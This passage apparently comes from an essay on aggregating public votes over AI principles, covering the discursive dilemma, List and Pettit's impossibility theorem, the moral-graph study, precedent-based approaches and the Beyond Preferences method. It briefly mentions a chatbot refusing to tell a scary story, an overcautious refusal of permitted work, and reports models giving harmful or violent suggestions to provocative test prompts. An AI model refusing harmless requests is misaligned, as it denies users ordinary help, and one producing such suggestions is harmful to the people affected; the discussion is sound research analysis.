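Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a list of principles together with its executor, and the same reasoning applies to a ballot. If voters approve only the list, a company can alter many decisions without changing the list, by replacing the model that interprets it or changing the instructions to the judge. A ballot that named the model, the instructions and the rule for combining principles would prevent this, but it would require a new vote, or at least a new test, whenever the company changed one of them.

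Most voters couldn't judge such a package from a technical description and would need to see what it does in particular cases. Huang and colleagues regret not showing their participants examples of model behaviour, which could have connected the abstract statements to their effects. A voter who had seen the refusal to tell a scary story might well have voted differently on "least scary".

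## Do votes on principles and votes on cases agree?

If voters see how a principle works in particular cases, they can vote on the cases as well as on the principle. The two sets of votes can contradict each other even if every voter is consistent.

### A rule that everyone accepts

Suppose three voters agree that a chatbot should answer a question about a private person if and only if the information is already public and the asker has a plausible need for it. A man asks where his former business partner now works, and the voters judge his request as follows:

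| Voter | Already public? | Plausible need? | Answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority finds that it holds, so under the rule the chatbot should answer. But two of the three voters want it to refuse. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars studied in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One majority of judges can accept that the contract was valid, and another that the defendant broke it, while most judges find the defendant not liable.

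*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a more extreme case, in which three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if three conditions all hold. Each condition passes by two votes to one, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice because each rejects a different condition. Similarly, if a chatbot's rule had three conditions for answering and people voted on each separately, the chatbot could answer a request that every voter wanted it to refuse.

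The conflict can also arise when people vote on the principle itself. List's *The theory of judgment aggregation* illustrates this with an example about budget deficits, which can be adapted to a chatbot. Suppose the principle is that the chatbot should answer whenever the information is public. One third of voters accept the principle, think this information is public and want an answer. Another third agree that it is public but reject the principle and want a refusal. The remaining third accept the principle but think the information is private, so they also want a refusal. Two thirds of voters accept the principle and two thirds think the information is public, but only one third want the chatbot to answer.

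A company that polled these people about principles would therefore do the opposite of one that polled them about responses. Developers already start from responses when they train on human comparisons, and from principles when they use Constitutional AI.

### List and Pettit's theorem

Requiring a larger or smaller majority doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit consider a group of two or more people who judge a set of statements, including at least P, Q, "P and Q" and "not both P and Q". Each person's judgments are complete (they accept every statement or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from the statements they accept). The group's judgments should have the same properties, and the procedure for reaching them should meet three conditions:

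- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which person holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a statement depends only on what individuals think of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The theorem is that no procedure can do all this. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters counts, so two statements with equal support must get the same verdict. The proof uses a group with an odd number of members, n. Three of them judge P and Q as the voters in the table judged the two conditions. Half of the others accept both P and Q, and half accept neither. Then P, Q and "not both" each have (n + 1)/2 supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it has rejected "not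 both", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". That implies P, which the group has rejected.

An even-sized group can split equally over "P and Q". That statement and its negation then have the same support, so the group must accept both or neither, but it isn't allowed to do either.

As with Arrow's theorem, anyone using these votes in practice has to choose which condition to give up. Giving up only anonymity doesn't help, because later work that List reviews found that only a dictatorship then meets the other conditions.

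### Which votes should count?

Most practical solutions give up systematicity by treating some statements as more basic than others. If the organizers count votes on the conditions and derive the response from them, every decision comes with reasons. A user who gets a refusal can find out which condition failed and dispute it. However, the chatbot may do what most voters, or even all of them, oppose.

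This method also rewards dishonesty. Voter 2 wants a refusal and can get one by pretending to think the information is private. List explains that a procedure is safe from this kind of manipulation only if the group's judgment on each statement depends solely on individual judgments of that statement, and extra support for a statement never counts against it.

Voting on the case itself gives the majority the response it wants, and nobody can gain by lying in a single yes-or-no vote. But the group has no shared reason for its decision. If the next user asks for a former partner's home address, the refusal in the first case gives no guidance, because voters 2 and 3 voted to refuse for different reasons. This is a serious problem for a chatbot because nobody will vote on most of the requests it receives.

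The organizers can also put the questions in an order of priority. The group takes a majority vote on each question in turn, unless its earlier decisions already settle the answer. In the example, the order determines the result:

| Order of questions | Already public? | Plausible need? | Answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, need, answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer, public, need | Yes | No | No |
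| Answer, need, public | No | Yes | No |

Each order overrules exactly one majority, so whoever sets the order chooses which majority is overruled. List and Pettit point out that logic doesn't determine the right order, because one person's premise may be another person's conclusion. For example, someone may be more certain that a particular answer would help a stalker than they are of any general condition, and may use that case to test the principle.

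Another method sets no priorities and instead selects the consistent set of judgments that differs least from the voters' own. Here, the three rows of the table tie.

The group could instead accept only statements with very large majorities. Suppose the largest set of statements that conflict only when taken all together has k members. If every accepted statement has more than (k − 1)/k of the vote, any k of them share at least one supporter, and since that person is consistent, the statements can't conflict. In the example, k is 3, so a statement needs more than two thirds of the vote. None has that much, so the group decides nothing, but the chatbot still has to respond. A rule with nine conditions would require majorities above 90 per cent. The seven instructions in the previous section, which can't all be followed, each have exactly 6/7 support, the limit for a set of seven.

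The dilemma disappears if the voters can be ordered in a line, perhaps from most permissive to most cautious, so that the supporters of each statement are all on one side of its opponents. With an odd number of voters, the majority then agrees with the middle voter on every statement. If voter 3 had rejected both conditions instead of one, the group's judgments would have matched voter 2's. Discussion may bring people closer to such a pattern, but the organizers can't rely on that.

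In this example, it would be better to check whether the information is public than to vote on it. If it is public, voter 3 has to accept both conditions, and two of the three voters want an answer. If it isn't, all three want a refusal. Votes on conditions and votes on cases should conflict less often when the organizers only hold votes on questions that nobody can look up.

### People who disagree with themselves

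Votes on principles and votes on cases can also conflict when one person supports a principle but objects to what it requires. No voting rule can remove this contradiction, because it is already on a single ballot. In the discursive dilemma, by contrast, each voter is consistent and only the totals conflict.

The totals sometimes reveal such contradictions. If two thirds of people think one condition holds and two thirds think the other does, at least one third must think both do. A third of the voters in the example want an answer, so everyone can be consistent. If everybody accepted the rule but only a fifth wanted an answer, at least 13 per cent would be contradicting themselves. To identify them, the organizers would need to link each person's votes on principles to their votes on cases.

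Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that support for abstract principles often reflects non-attitudes, which are opinions people express on questions they have never seriously considered. They suggest testing this by comparing support for different wordings, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". They call these logically equivalent, which is debatable, since a chatbot can deceive someone with true statements. Their more useful suggestion is to make people choose between principles and check whether their general endorsements predict their choices in concrete cases.

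The public exercises run by Anthropic and OpenAI can't show whether votes on principles and votes on cases agree, because neither asked the same people to judge both principles and responses. The available experiments measure parts of the problem.

*C3AI* (2025) compares the responses that principles favour with those that people chose. Principles that describe a trait, such as "Be a reliable assistant", were about 5 per cent less likely to match people's choices than principles that describe an action, such as "Provide a reliable response". Anyone who endorses one wording would presumably endorse the other, so a vote on principles could easily miss a difference that affects behaviour. The difference is small, though, and doesn't measure whether people contradict their own principles.

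A survey in *Beyond Preferences* shows that when people agree with nearly every principle, their ratings don't help much in predicting which list of principles people will prefer. Fifty people each rated six principles drawn from two lists. Their personal agreement on a five-point scale averaged 4.6 for one list and 4.4 for the other, and the difference was not statistically significant. Another 51 people compared the complete lists, and 41 of them preferred the one with the slightly lower average. But different people answered the two questions, and neither group judged any AI responses, so this isn't direct evidence of a gap between votes on principles and votes on cases.

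A person's vote on a principle can conflict with their vote on a case without either being a mistake. Someone may support honesty as a general guide and still want a chatbot to keep a surprise party secret. The people running the vote can't tell from these two answers whether this person would add an exception to the principle or change their mind about the party, so they would have to show the person both answers and ask.

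### The moral graph

One way to narrow the gap is to start with a case and ask people what matters in it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with a sample of 500 Americans representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons rioters used on 6 January 2021.

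GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider. If somebody answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a values card, which lists what a person attends to when acting on a value. These cards are more specific than most principles. For example, separate cards under "honesty" cover the strength of the evidence for a claim, how a listener might misunderstand, and being true to oneself. The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of participants, and removing duplicates left 85 values.

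The researchers then connected the values. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers considered a new value wiser if it clarified what was important about the old one, or balanced it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needed the old value in that context. If a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one in the moral graph. The finished graph had 100 arrows. One goes from giving users a list of viewpoints to helping them work out their own view, which the majority judged wiser.

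The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, to find the best value for a context. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values with high scores. Suppose arrows run from B to A, from C to A and from A to D. With the algorithm's usual settings, if B and C each score 1, A scores 2.7 and D scores 3.3, even though two arrows point to A and only one points to D. D scores higher because most of A's score is added to its own, although nobody compared D with B or C. Ranking D first makes sense only if wisdom is transitive, meaning that a value wiser than A is also wiser than everything A improves on.

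Klingefjord and colleagues' method is a vote, although they reject voting on values because they think it favours average opinions and ignores context. The alternatives are values, each arrow is the result of a majority vote between two of them in one context, and PageRank combines the results. As in other majority votes, cycles can occur. The researchers found one small cycle and ignored its arrows when they ranked the values.

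They hope the method will also find expertise without anyone appointing experts. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging but covers only one value on one topic.

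*New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed participants their own value placed between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its place was fair. Showing it between the two may have made the result easier to accept.

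A more serious concern is that the ballots were one-sided. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could measure how much of the agreement came from the writing by showing other participants a story about the opposite change.

The graph brings principles closer to cases, because every arrow applies to a stated context. But a model still has to recognize the context and decide which response fits the winning card. When Klingefjord and colleagues published the study, they didn't yet know whether people would like a model trained on the graph. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that all three researchers contributed to, describes the wider family of structured approaches to values as "still mostly theoretical".

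### Decided cases as precedents

Courts combine rules and cases by treating earlier decisions as precedents. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that AI models resemble judges, who start with written rules, look at how earlier courts applied them and extend the pattern to a new case. A model similarly extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. Some researchers now build collections of decided cases for AI systems to reason from.

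People could supply the precedents by voting on the right response in each case, but several rules usually fit the same decisions. Suppose voters want the chatbot to answer when the information is public and the asker needs it, and to refuse when the information is private, whether or not the asker needs it. These three precedents fit both the rule "answer if the information is public" and the rule "answer if the information is public and the asker needs it". The two rules lead to different responses when someone asks for public information without needing it. Caputo explains that judges settle such cases by appealing to considerations like justice or policy. A chatbot's developers would have to decide which considerations the chatbot may use, or let it choose.

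Majority votes can also create precedents that match no voter's principle. Suppose one voter wants the chatbot to answer whenever the information is public, another whenever the asker needs it, and a third whenever the answer is harmless. A majority then wants an answer exactly when at least two of the three conditions hold. This rule is consistent, and a model could learn it from the decisions, but none of the voters proposed it.

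The order of decisions matters too. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. By September, those decisions limit what it can consistently say about other spending. If precedents are binding, a chatbot's treatment of a new request could depend on which cases happened to reach the voters first.

Precedents bind judges more firmly than training examples bind models. Judges may have to follow an earlier decision they think is wrong, although higher courts can sometimes overturn it. A training example only makes similar responses more likely, and thousands of other examples can outweigh it. Judges also give reasons that later courts can use. A chatbot can give reasons too, but they don't commit it to treating the next user the same way.

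In a system of precedents, people vote on responses to the cases they see. The response to any other case depends on which similarities between cases count, and people don't vote on that unless the organizers hold another vote.

### Learning principles from people's reasons

If several principles fit the same choice, the organizers can ask people why they made it. *Beyond Preferences* gives an example in which a user wrote to a chatbot in nonsense words and an annotator preferred the longer of two replies. The annotator thought the shorter reply, which asked the user to rephrase the request in English, sounded dismissive. Without that explanation, someone might have guessed that the principle was that the chatbot should be thorough.

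*Beyond Preferences* draws principles from such reasons, then keeps those that best predict people's choices, as Inverse Constitutional AI does. It draws a second set from a survey that asked people what rules AI should follow in general. The survey has no choices to predict, so the paper groups similar statements and keeps the groups whose members are most alike. The final list has five principles from each source.

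The general principles are included because votes on cases rarely reveal principles that a model already follows. If a chatbot never insults anyone, annotators have no insults to object to. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5 per cent of the reasons annotators gave for their choices but in 10.7 per cent of the survey answers. For fairness, the figures were 0.7 and 11.5 per cent. Some disagreement between votes on principles and votes on cases may therefore arise because people had different situations in mind.

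Of 51 people, 41 preferred this combined list. The other list used only annotators' choices, not their reasons or the survey answers. The combined list also contained the general principles, so the comparison doesn't show that asking for reasons made the difference. All 70 comments in which people said they valued safety, ethics or fairness favoured the combined list, which suggests that the general principles mattered more than the reasons.

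Nobody votes on a principle while the method selects the list. The scores measure how well a principle predicts choices or how similar the statements in a group are. *Beyond Preferences* warns against treating them as evidence of support, since the people who supplied the data never saw the principles. The method produces a draft, which the people concerned would still have to discuss and ratify. That vote should probably be between complete lists, since the survey participants had clear preferences between lists but hardly any between single principles.

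Even a vote on complete lists of principles would not show whether people accept the results in particular cases. The researchers trained a small model on each of two lists and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. They coded the responses themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of those from the model trained on the preferred list and 37 per cent of those from the other. The survey participants who chose between the lists did not see these responses, because many of the prompts were too toxic to show them.
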